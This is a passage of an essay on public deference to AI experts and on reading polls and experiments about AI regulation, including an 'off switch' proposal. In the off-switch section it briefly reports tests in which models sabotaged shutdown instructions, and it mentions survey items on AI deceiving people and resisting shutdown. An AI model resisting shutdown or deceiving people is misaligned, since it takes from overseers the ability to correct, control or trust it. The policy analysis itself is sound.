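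Some of the forecasts were far off. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important ones. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July.

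On this evidence, a citizen who discounted the people with the most to gain would have had worse forecasts. Company leaders did best, and Todd also ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate predictions, with events moving 70–90% as fast as it described. The leaders want to build powerful AI, while the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, wants to delay it. Agreement between people with opposite aims is usually a good sign, but it is a weaker one here because both sides gain attention when the public believes that AI is advancing quickly.

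Luck may also have played a part. Anyone who always predicts rapid progress will look skilled in a period of rapid progress. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so a forecaster who gets ten of them right may have made only one correct guess, about the overall pace of progress. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI could arrive by 2030, also chose which forecasts to discuss and included some of his own.

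Shorter-range forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares one survey's median forecasts with the results. Respondents expected AI to reach 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, and it reached 40.7%. They expected 62% on a hacking test, and the result was 82%. Todd, who was more bullish than most of the panel he joined in August 2025, expected only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 94% by September. It evidently matters a good deal which forecasters a citizen listens to.

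Predicting what AI can do is also different from predicting its effects. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) writes that Hinton now admits the mistake, and that AI has made workers more productive without eliminating their jobs. Bolt treats this as a reason to doubt AI "doomerism". The mistake shows that a great AI researcher can misjudge how an industry will respond, but one wrong forecast about jobs is poor evidence about AI takeover. Most of the forecasters Todd discusses, however, correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output so far.

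Someone who is good at predicting AI progress may not be good at predicting what a law will do. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that experts develop reliable intuition only where events follow regular patterns and the expert gets long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, but political forecasting mostly doesn't. Philip Tetlock scored political experts' predictions over about two decades and found that on average they did little better than chance. He later identified superforecasters, who do much better on questions about the next few months or years. But they underestimated AI progress despite their skill in geopolitics, which suggests that forecasting skill in one field may not carry over to another.

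People who forecast the effects of AI laws also wait much longer for feedback than people who forecast benchmark scores, and governments have been slow to collect the evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compared several jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that most had no rule on reporting AI incidents. Nobody can yet have seen the results of enough AI safety laws to be good at predicting which ones will work. People who have regulated medicines or aircraft at least have practice at predicting how companies respond to safety rules, even if they know little about AI.

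### The conditions for deference, applied to AI

Deference is justified to the extent that a field has real expertise, its experts agree, they reached their views independently, their interests don't distort their advice, laypeople can identify them, and the question is factual. AI experts meet some of these conditions well and others badly.

Machine-learning and safety researchers are experts on AI systems. They can explain what a model does, test what it can do and, judging by Todd's results, predict AI progress better than the public can. But they have no comparable record on the effects of AI laws. Lawyers and economists have older expertise in parts of the problem, such as what a bill's wording requires or how firms respond to the threat of a lawsuit.

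How much experts agree depends on the policy. Most of the experts in the 2024 survey expected incident reporting to work, but Amodei and Lifland, who both take the risk of catastrophe seriously, disagree about a pause. In *TASTE*, the safety researchers clearly agreed with one another only when they were strongly confident, which is a reason to ask experts how confident they are.

Independence is a greater weakness than it looks. If forecasters had made separate mistakes, roughly as many would have overestimated AI as underestimated it. Instead, nearly all of them erred in the same direction. When experts estimate a number, such as the year in which AI will reach some level, statisticians can work out how many independent experts a group is worth:

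effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here *n* is the number of experts and *r* is the correlation between any two experts' errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With a correlation of 0.2, 76 experts are worth about five independent ones, and a thousand are still worth only about five, so a larger survey would hardly help. Adding people who use different methods, such as economists who have studied how earlier technologies spread, would help more.

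Experts on all sides of this field have interests that could bias them, though this doesn't show that any of them are wrong. In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those who worked for companies. Salaries and shares may have made the company staff too trusting, but people who distrust AI companies may also avoid working for them, and staff may know about precautions that outsiders can't see. Some university researchers rely on company grants or hope for company jobs. Safety nonprofits raise money from donors who fear a catastrophe. Sceptics have reputations to protect. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, renamed their newsletter after their thesis, which they are also expanding into a book.

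Calvert's work on biased advisers implies that statements against a speaker's interest are more informative. It is therefore more striking that 39% of company experts lack confidence in companies than that 60% of university experts do. The two groups also held similar views on whether the government could regulate AI effectively, so where they work probably doesn't explain much of their opinion on that question.

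Laypeople can easily find AI experts, but the usual signs of expertise identify the wrong kind for many policy questions. A famous discovery or a senior job at an AI company is evidence that someone understands AI, but not that they know whether a licensing agency would catch violations. Newspapers tend to call both technical and policy specialists "AI experts", as did Pew. Laypeople also can't settle disputes within the field by deferring to well-known researchers, who disagree about timelines.

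A question's wording doesn't always show whether it is factual. "When will AI surpass human experts?" is factual, even if the answer is uncertain. "Will AI have a positive impact on the country?" sounds similar, but two people who expect the same future could answer differently because one cares more about economic growth and the other about job security.

### How far to defer on particular questions

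| Question | Whom to ask | How far to defer |
|---|---|---|
| What can today's models do? | Machine-learning and safety researchers | Almost completely |
| What would this bill require, and of which companies? | Lawyers | Almost completely |
| How capable will models be in a year? | AI forecasters with good records | Mostly, remembering that they can all err the same way |
| Would testing or incident reporting reduce harm? | Safety researchers, together with people who have enforced similar rules | Partly |
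| Would a pause reduce harm? | Specialists in AI, economics and international relations | A little, since no group has a record |
| How much delay to new medicines is acceptable? | Nobody | Not at all |

As an example of partial deference, suppose you think an incident-reporting law is as likely as not to reduce harm, and you hear that 80% of surveyed experts expect it to. If you treated 76 of them as independent and each as right 60% of the time, you would be practically certain that the law would work. If you counted them as only five independent experts, with four in favour and one against, you would be about 77% confident. The lower figure is much easier to defend. You might lower your confidence further because the survey asked about a measure that developers had already adopted, not about a law requiring it.

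When experts are deeply divided, a citizen can still learn from the range of their opinions. Erdil expects slower progress than many specialists but still gives a one in five chance that AI will overtake human experts before 2029. A citizen who is certain this couldn't happen within a few years is therefore more confident than Erdil, while one who is certain it will happen has to explain why Erdil and other informed sceptics are wrong. How to vote on a pause also depends on whether it would work and how much it would delay useful products. But the range gives voters reason to prefer laws that do some good whether progress is fast or slow, and to be wary of any that would be disastrous if one side turned out to be wrong.

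## What opinion polls show, and what they cannot show

Few people who answer a poll about AI rules have read a bill or asked an expert about one. A poll only records what people prefer, so it has no standard for marking their answers right or wrong. But it can give some idea of how much people have thought about a policy. Those who have thought about it should change their answer when the policy changes in a way that matters, and give much the same answer if a pollster asks about the same policy again a few months later.

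### One poll in detail

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June. In each of the main questions, people had to choose between two of three approaches. Under "mandatory standards", companies would have to build safeguards into their most advanced models, including protections against bioweapons and loss of human control. With no regulation, only users would be responsible for illegal activity. A ban would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research had shown they would be safe.

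| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Required or voluntary government review of models | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |

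Support for a ban on more powerful AI was 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative. Support for keeping data centres out of the respondent's community fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed, although the wording of that option stayed the same. People can give such answers without being confused. Someone who prefers standards to a ban, and a ban to no regulation, will choose the ban only when the alternative is no regulation. But a campaigner could quote either figure, and a reader who sees only "63% support a ban" will be misled.

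The guardrails for data centres also included job protections such as retraining, so some people may have chosen them for reasons unrelated to safety.

Across eight questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78%. Two of the questions were about testing before release, and both gave arguments for and against. Requiring companies to run the tests themselves had 71% support, while having government experts run them had 59%. Some people may trust the government less than the companies, or may just have disliked the word "government", but the poll can't show which.

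The AI Policy Institute writes that it paired each option "against its strongest objection", but the full wording in its *AI Toplines* (2026) doesn't support this claim for the 78% result. The standards option lists the disasters it would prevent and doesn't mention any drawbacks, such as slower development or higher prices. Several other questions state objections, and support for oversight was usually lower on those.

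The institute favours strict rules, and it wrote the questions itself. It recruited respondents from online panels of people who had volunteered to take surveys. Its margin of error, 4.2 percentage points, allows for chance but not for differences between volunteers and everyone else. To reduce that problem, the institute weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. In 2023 it also paid the polling company YouGov to repeat some of its questions and got similar results, though YouGov's respondents are volunteers too.

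### What 86% agreed to

The most popular proposal in the poll was a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. Of those polled, 86% agreed that there should be one and 6% disagreed, with hardly any difference between the parties.

The institute acknowledges that the question didn't say how the switch would work. Its report describes three ways it could. A government could control access to the specialised chips that powerful models need. A developer could cut off its customers or restrict what a model can do. Somebody could disconnect a data centre from its power supply or network.

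Each of these could fail or do harm. A developer can't cut off a model whose weights anyone can download, because copies will be running on other people's computers. Disconnecting a data centre might also disable a hospital that relies on it. Whoever holds the switch could misuse it, and so could a hacker who gained access. A system also might not always comply, since the institute cites tests in which models sabotaged instructions to shut down.

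A person can want an off switch without having considered any of this or judged any particular way of providing one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the 86% split equally into three groups, each of which would accept only one of the three mechanisms. A bill that specified any one mechanism would then have the support of less than 29% of voters.

The same thing can happen with any policy that has a popular name. In a discussion of its own AI poll, the magazine The Argument notes that support for a universal basic income "depends on what people mean", since the payment could be $15,000 or $50,000. A legislator can still learn from the off-switch result that very few voters object in principle to a power to shut AI down.

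### Where pollsters agree and where wording matters

Groups with different aims find large majorities for regulation. *National AI Toplines*, from the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, reports 2,257 likely voters' answers to the group's questions in November 2025, during a fight in Congress over federal override. Navigator Research, another progressive organisation, published *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the survey company Verasight published *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a university centre, is especially useful because the centre drew its panel from a random sample instead of relying on volunteers.

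| Pollster | Question | For stricter rules | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Support or oppose independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% | 11% |
| Demand Progress | National safety standards before release, or companies decide for themselves | 86% | 7% |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Has government done too little or too much to regulate AI? | 68% | 8% |
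| Navigator Research | More regulation or less? | 66% | 12% |

Support is highest where the question left people no easy middle answer, or where the alternative was to let companies check themselves. Annenberg let people say that the amount of regulation was about right, and 22% did. Even so, supporters of stricter rules outnumber opponents by more than five to one in every row.

In two polls, most respondents still supported AI regulation when asked to consider a possible drawback. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of adults would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, according to *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a summary of polls from the consumer campaign group Public Citizen. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even when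 told that America might lose its lead as a result.

Respondents seem to want more regulation of AI in particular, not of everything. In the Demand Progress survey, 68% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little, and 21% worried more that it would regulate AI too much. On business in general, the same people split 44% to 45%. Most Republicans thought too much regulation was the greater danger for business, but too little was the greater danger for AI.

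They can also tell some AI harms apart. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked almost 6,200 people which of five harms should lead to major fines or penalties for the AI company responsible. The survey was for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. Nationally, 70% said yes if the company's system gave instructions to a terrorist, 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant, 58% if it caused a major error in a legal case, and 43% if it gave a student incorrect help. If people simply wanted to punish AI companies for anything, their answers wouldn't have differed this much between harms.

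Poll results on federal override of state AI laws are much harder to interpret. Demand Progress asked whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws, and 35% said they shouldn't. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 16% would bar states from regulating AI. The institute also offered a third answer, that states could regulate "until Congress passes federal legislation", and half of the respondents chose it.

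The institute adds this half to the 20% who would let states set their own rules, and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. It could equally have added the half to the 16% and reported that two-thirds would let a federal law end state regulation. Demand Progress asked about that situation more directly, and found that 53% wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed, while 34% wanted a single national standard. The two polls therefore seem to conflict on whether most people would want a federal law to override state rules.

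Demand Progress had just asked several questions that described override as a Republican plan, which may have turned some respondents against it. But many had probably never considered what should happen to state laws after a federal one passes. The phrase "until Congress passes federal legislation" sounds like a reasonable compromise to someone thinking only about the present. The dispute is over what a federal law should replace, so Congress cannot get a clear instruction from either poll.

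### Whom people would put in charge

Navigator Research found that Americans most trusted independent experts, who work for neither the government nor the industry, to regulate AI. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Respondents most often wanted international scientific organisations, government regulators or independent scientific bodies to decide how companies develop advanced AI, and the companies themselves came fourth.

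Pew Research Center's 2024 survey found that most adults had little confidence in either the government or companies to handle AI well. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats have since become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. Trust in the government on this issue evidently depends partly on who is in power, which may help explain the appeal of an independent body.

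*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found more hesitation in a survey of 2,000 adults for the research organisation RAND. In that survey, 78% rated the importance of overseeing the most capable AI at six or more out of ten. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". More than half of those who chose one of the listed groups picked either a partnership between countries or one between government and companies. Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could also mean that people distrusted everyone on the list. In the Bryson Gillette survey, one in five respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

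Verasight's respondents were also less certain about a particular dispute than about a general principle. Asked who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% weren't sure. Asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a particular model was safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

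So people seem willing to defer, but many haven't decided to whom. Like "off switch", "independent experts" describes something almost everyone would want. But a law has to name an agency or appoint specific people, and most specialists in AI safety have some connection to a company, a campaign or a funder.

### Opinions made up on the spot

People sometimes give opinions on subjects they know nothing about. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about the "Public Affairs Act", which didn't exist, and about a third offered an opinion. People could do the same when asked about real AI policies. In Verasight's poll, 89% supported independent review, but the published answers did not include "not sure". When the same sample was then asked about a real safety dispute and could say they didn't know enough, more than half did.

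The political scientist Philip Converse made the classic case for taking such answers less seriously. In a 1964 essay, he examined surveys in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, so many people changed sides, in both directions, that Converse thought only a minority held real opinions and the rest answered almost at random. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that much of this instability came from vague questions, which even people with settled views might answer differently on different days.

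John Zaller offered an explanation between these two in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people have no fixed opinion, only a mixture of half-remembered arguments and feelings, some on each side, and that they answer from whatever comes to mind. Mentioning bioweapons in a question brings different thoughts to mind than mentioning red tape.

Zaller's theory implies that a steady total can hide a lot of individual change. Suppose that each voter has heard ten things about a testing rule, seven favourable and three unfavourable, and each time they are polled, they answer according to the one they happen to remember. Two polls will both show 70% support, but 42% of the voters will have switched sides between them (0.7 × 0.3 = 21% in each direction).

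Pollsters can detect this only by asking the same people again. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 adults in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. It measured the correlation between people's first and second answers, which would be 0 if they were unrelated and 1 if they matched perfectly. The correlation was 0.64 for the expected impact of AI on the country, 0.55 for local data centres, and 0.66 for how often people had used AI in the past month. People's views on AI's impact were therefore far from random, and about as consistent as their reports of their own habits. But Annenberg gives no such figure for its question on regulation, and a person with a steady feeling about AI may still have no steady view on audits or liability.

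Polls can also exaggerate support because some people tend to agree with any statement put to them. The off-switch question is open to this problem because it presented a statement to agree or disagree with and no argument against it. Among the AI and machine-learning workers in the Bryson Gillette survey, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was their most popular option, so some of them must have supported both.

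One way to check for automatic agreement is to offer people opposite statements. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults and found that 45% at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35% that it would make life worse. If most people agreed with everything, both figures would be well above half. Automatic agreement may therefore add several points to the 86% for an off switch, but it's very unlikely to account for most of it.

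### Support that nobody has attacked

The AI Policy Institute gave opponents of testing a sentence or two to make their case. In a real campaign, opponents repeat their arguments for months, find awkward details in the bill and recruit people voters already trust. Support for a policy in a poll may therefore be closer to its maximum than to its level on election day. But supporters would campaign too, and an AI disaster could help them more than any advertisement.

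Zaller's theory implies that while party leaders broadly agree, people who follow politics hear mostly one message. Once the leaders take opposite sides, those people accept their own side's arguments and reject the others, so opinion splits by party. AI regulation hasn't yet divided voters as much as most issues. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), Democrats were 65 percentage points more likely than Republicans to think that Kamala Harris would have handled it better than Donald Trump. That gap is large, but it was the smallest among the eight issues in the survey.

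The Demand Progress survey hints that a party label could change people's answers. Without any label, 57% of Democrats said states should be allowed to make their own AI laws. After reading that the bill to stop them came mainly from Trump and some Republicans in Congress, 71% said Democratic leaders should oppose it. The two questions weren't identical, so the label may not explain the whole difference.

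Opinion can also move quickly when no party label is involved. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 65% to 68%.

### What people know about AI and its laws

Most Americans understand that chatbots make mistakes. Eom and colleagues found that 74% agreed that an AI's definite answer might still be wrong, and 68% rejected the idea that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up. Fewer people knew the less obvious facts. 51% rejected the claim that a well-written prompt will always get the truth from an AI, and 31% neither agreed nor disagreed.

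People gain this kind of knowledge by using a chatbot, and it helps little with questions such as whether annual audits would catch a dangerous model. The Bryson Gillette survey asked people which of 16 things AI could already do. About a quarter got at least 12 right, and 15% got seven or fewer. Just under half knew that AI could deceive people, and fewer knew that it could act to prevent its own shutdown.

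None of these surveys tested what people know about AI law. A German government survey of 1,506 people in 2023 came closer by asking whether they had heard of the European Union's planned AI rules. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, used the answers to model how people's opinions were related. Awareness of the rules depended mainly on how actively people looked for information about AI. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on political leanings and on whether people thought the EU's rules were adequate. But people can have heard of the rules, and even think them too weak, without knowing anything they require.

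In Annenberg's surveys, only 1% of respondents were unsure whether the government had regulated AI too much or too little, but 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. The centre's press release reports that 52% favoured the federal government but omits the 33%. Readers could easily assume that the other 48% preferred the states, when only 15% did.

Elected officials are often unsure too. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 22% of them answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect the American economy, and 26% when asked about international conflict. Annenberg's figures for the general public were 17% on the economy and 30% on competition with China. The questions differed, and the officials answered in 2022 and 2023, when less evidence was available. Still, people involved in politics also admit ignorance about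 AI, and an official who answers "don't know" may have thought harder about the question than a voter with a firm opinion.

### Estimating what informed citizens would want

To estimate informed opinion, political scientists compare people who are similar in age, income and education but differ in knowledge. They then predict how each person would answer a poll question if they had scored full marks on a knowledge test, and average the predictions. Polling only the best-informed people could mislead, because they also tend to be older, richer and better educated, and may want different things for those reasons.

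Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all voters are under 50 and half are older, and that they are considering a testing law.

| Age | Share who are well informed | Support among the well informed | Support among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| 50 and over | 60% | 70% | 70% |

An ordinary poll would find 61% support for the law. Among well-informed voters, support is 67.5%, but three-quarters of them are over 50. If every voter were well informed, 60% of the younger half and 70% of the older half would support the law, or 65% overall. Knowledge therefore adds four points, and the other 2.5 points of the gap arise because well-informed voters are older. Real studies use the same reasoning but adjust for many characteristics at once.

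Larry Bartels used this method on six US presidential elections in *Uninformed Votes* (1996). He estimated that sitting presidents had done almost five percentage points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democrats almost two points better. So voters' mistakes didn't entirely cancel out. Scott Althaus applied the method to opinions about policy and found that the majority would sometimes switch sides if people knew more.

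In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), Bryan Caplan used a 1996 survey of 1,510 members of the public and 250 economists to estimate what ordinary Americans would think if they had an economist's training but kept their own incomes, job security and politics. Most of the gap between the two groups remained after he adjusted for those factors, and he concluded that the public was making systematic errors. His argument depends on the economists being right. It would be much harder to make about AI laws, because no group of experts has a comparable claim to know which ones work.

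The method has weaknesses even when nobody relies on experts. Two people of the same age, income and party may differ in ways the survey didn't measure. One may have studied AI because it already frightened them, in which case the fear led to the knowledge. Informed people may also share a misconception that no quiz would reveal, such as underestimating how companies will react to a rule.

None of the AI polls described here includes such an estimate. The nearest substitute is the Bryson Gillette survey, which grouped people by their scores on the 16 questions. It asked whether companies should develop "expert-level" AI, which could match skilled humans at a wide range of tasks. Among high scorers, 71% said that companies should never develop it, or should do so only after confirming that people could control it and make it safe. The figure was 58% for middle scorers and 45% for low scorers.

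These are raw comparisons and probably exaggerate the effect of knowledge. Nearly half of the high scorers were at least 55, and older people worry more about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 41% of those under 35. The test also gave marks for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down. Anyone who believes those things has a reason to be cautious, so some of the link between high scores and caution was built into the test.

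The result changes when people rate their own knowledge. Among those who described their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of people who scored low on the test. Some of those who rated themselves highly may have overestimated their knowledge, and others may have worked in the industry and known things the test didn't cover.

We therefore can't conclude that knowing more about AI makes people want stricter rules, but there is little sign that it turns them against rules altogether. Heavy regulation was among the three most popular approaches at every level of tested and self-described knowledge, and neither the AI experts Pew surveyed nor the graduate students in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' study differed much from the public on regulation. Better-informed citizens would probably still want the government to oversee advanced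 AI. It is much harder to guess whether they would choose audits, liability or a pause, because a quiz about what AI can do doesn't test whether people understand what those policies would change.

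## What experiments show about how citizens change their minds

When two polls get different answers, researchers often can't tell which difference in wording mattered. In an experiment, they assign people to groups at random and treat the groups differently in one respect, so they can say what caused any difference in the answers. Most experiments relevant to AI policy measure what changes people's opinions. Researchers also need a standard of correctness to judge whether a change is an improvement, and they rarely have one for AI rules.

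### Choosing between imaginary rules

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can work out how much each feature affects the choice. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports one conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in seven countries. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. A proposal's purpose was either to protect people from AI harms or to promote innovation. Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally.

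People chose about 56% of the proposals that aimed at safety and 44% of those that aimed at innovation, a gap of 12 percentage points. Who would write the rules and where they would apply each had an effect only about a quarter as large. In roughly 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so when people had to choose between the two aims, they must have picked safety about 60% of the time. That is a clear majority, but much smaller than in most polls on AI regulation, probably because both options here were forms of regulation.

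| Country | Safety or innovation? | Governments or firms? | National or international? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
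| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |

People who saw AI as a risk to society, found its consequences unpredictable or expected it to harm them personally had a stronger preference for safety. Left–right ideology made little difference. People with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job had a preference for safety 8.5 points weaker than people with none of these, and a preference for government rules 8.6 points stronger. They may care less about safety because they know more about AI, or because they expect to gain more from it. The first explanation looks weaker, because people who answered three factual questions about AI correctly cared about safety as much as everyone else.

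Some choices had little to do with what the proposals said. People picked the proposal shown first 56% of the time, so position on the screen mattered about as much as whether a proposal aimed at safety. This doesn't distort the averages, because safety came first as often as innovation did. The preference for government rules was also three to four points stronger in the second and third topics people saw than in the first. It averaged only about three points overall, so it must have been close to zero in the first topic. Many respondents may have formed this preference during the survey.

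The proposals described aims and institutions, so the experiment can't show whether people recognise a policy instrument that works. Respondents learned that a proposal was meant to improve safety, but not whether it relied on audits, liability or a pause. Voters, by contrast, can usually tell from a bill's title that it is about safety, and have to judge whether its contents would make anyone safer. Researchers could run a conjoint experiment on instruments instead of aims, but they could score the answers only if they already knew which instruments worked.

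### Whether the source matters

If people defer to experts, a message should persuade them more when they believe an expert wrote it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans were each given an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as importing medicines or paying college athletes. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert wrote it, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose about one point more when the message was attributed to the human expert than when it was attributed to the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

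This doesn't mean that people ignore expertise, because both labels described an expert and nobody read a message they thought came from an amateur. The researchers also asked the model to cite evidence and expert endorsements, so even people who saw no label read appeals to authority. Every participant read a persuasive message, so some of the ten points may come from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

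The policies were deliberately unfamiliar, and few people had firm views on them, so the result is a better guide to AI audits than to abortion or gun control. It suggests that a well-written case for almost any technical AI rule could win some support, no matter who endorses it.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) also found, in an experiment on AI regulation, that it hardly mattered whether a message came from a scientist or a journalist. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* describes how they divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups read a message from one of these sources, saying either that AI can save energy or that it uses huge amounts of it. The fifth read nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, reading that AI uses huge amounts of energy raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by about five points. Reading that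 it can save energy lowered support by about four, though that result was less certain.

AI uses a great deal of electricity but can also help buildings waste less of it. A campaigner could therefore push opinion on regulation in either direction without saying anything false. Reading any of the messages also lowered people's ratings of their own knowledge by four or five points out of 100. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that participants hadn't previously tried to reconcile the two sides of the issue.

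### Telling people what experts agree on

Agreement among many experts should carry more weight than one expert's name, which may carry little. There are few experiments on consensus messages about AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two. The messages led people to think that scientists agreed, which made them more favourable and more hopeful about AI, and this in turn raised their support for AI research. Support for research is very different from support for an audit law, so most of the useful evidence has to come from studies of climate change and economics.

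*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) told some of its 10,527 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Before seeing this message, participants underestimated that figure by an average of 12 percentage points. The table gives the message's effects as fractions of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary.

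| What the message changed | Size of effect |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is real and that humans cause it | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | No direct effect |

People learned from the message what scientists think, but their own views on what should be done hardly changed. This may be reasonable, because scientists' agreement that humans cause climate change doesn't show that a carbon tax is better than a subsidy for heat pumps, or how much either should cost. A citizen could likewise learn that most specialists take AI catastrophe seriously and still have no reason to prefer audits to liability. It would be more useful to tell people what experts think of a particular rule, such as incident reporting, which most of the 76 specialists in the 2024 survey expected to be effective.

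In the climate experiment, the message worked better on people with less trust in climate scientists and on those with right-leaning views, probably because they had more to correct. This gives more hope that citizens can learn from experts than Kahan's finding that people accept an expert's credentials when the expert's conclusions suit their values. But the climate experiment's samples weren't representative of any country, and two-thirds of the participants had degrees.

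Economists report agreement about policies as well as facts, and the public often disagrees with them. Chicago Booth's *Economists versus everyone else* describes a comparison by Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales, who found an average gap of 35 percentage points between economists and the public. About three-quarters of the public thought that a "Buy American" policy was good for manufacturing jobs, compared with 11% of the economists. In *Economists and public opinion*, Johnston and Ballard (2016) told Americans how economists' opinions divided on five issues. Participants' trust in economists was lukewarm, and their opinions changed by only a small to moderate amount.

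*Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* reports that people tend to accept experts' authority on how to do something more than on whether to do it. For example, they might let an economist explain how to trade efficiently with another country, but find other members of the public at least as convincing on whether to trade with it at all. This is partly sensible, because whether to do something often depends on values. But it also depends on facts about consequences, and people who treat the whole question as a matter of opinion will ignore experts on those facts too. People became more receptive to economists when the researchers made them feel ignorant. Perhaps asking voters to explain how an AI audit works, before telling them what auditors think, would have a similar effect.

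### Party labels

A party's endorsement can save voters a lot of study, but it can also stop them from looking at the policy. Voters used to get few party cues on AI bills. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and found broad support in both parties for early AI rules. That may be changing. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but that Republicans had since come to view them more favourably and Democrats much less favourably.

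Good experiments on party cues and AI safety rules are scarce. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) comes close. It told people that either Democratic or Republican candidates had used AI deceptively, then asked whether regulation should focus on safety or innovation, and whether to halt the development of powerful AI. However, it varied which party had misused AI rather than which party backed a rule.

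Experiments on welfare and healthcare provide more direct evidence. For *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students a generous or a harsh welfare plan and told them which party supported it. Liberals backed even the harsh plan if Democrats did, and conservatives backed even the generous one if Republicans did. They mostly denied that the party label had influenced them. The political scientist John Bullock got a more hopeful result in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011). When he gave people a fuller description of a healthcare policy, the policy's contents affected their opinions at least as much as the party label did.

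Bullock's result probably depends on people understanding the policy description. Most people understand what it means to lose health insurance. But if a bill changes how much computing power a developer can use before it must commission an audit, the party label may be the only part they understand. None of these experiments tests whether the parties were right.

### Persuading people and informing them

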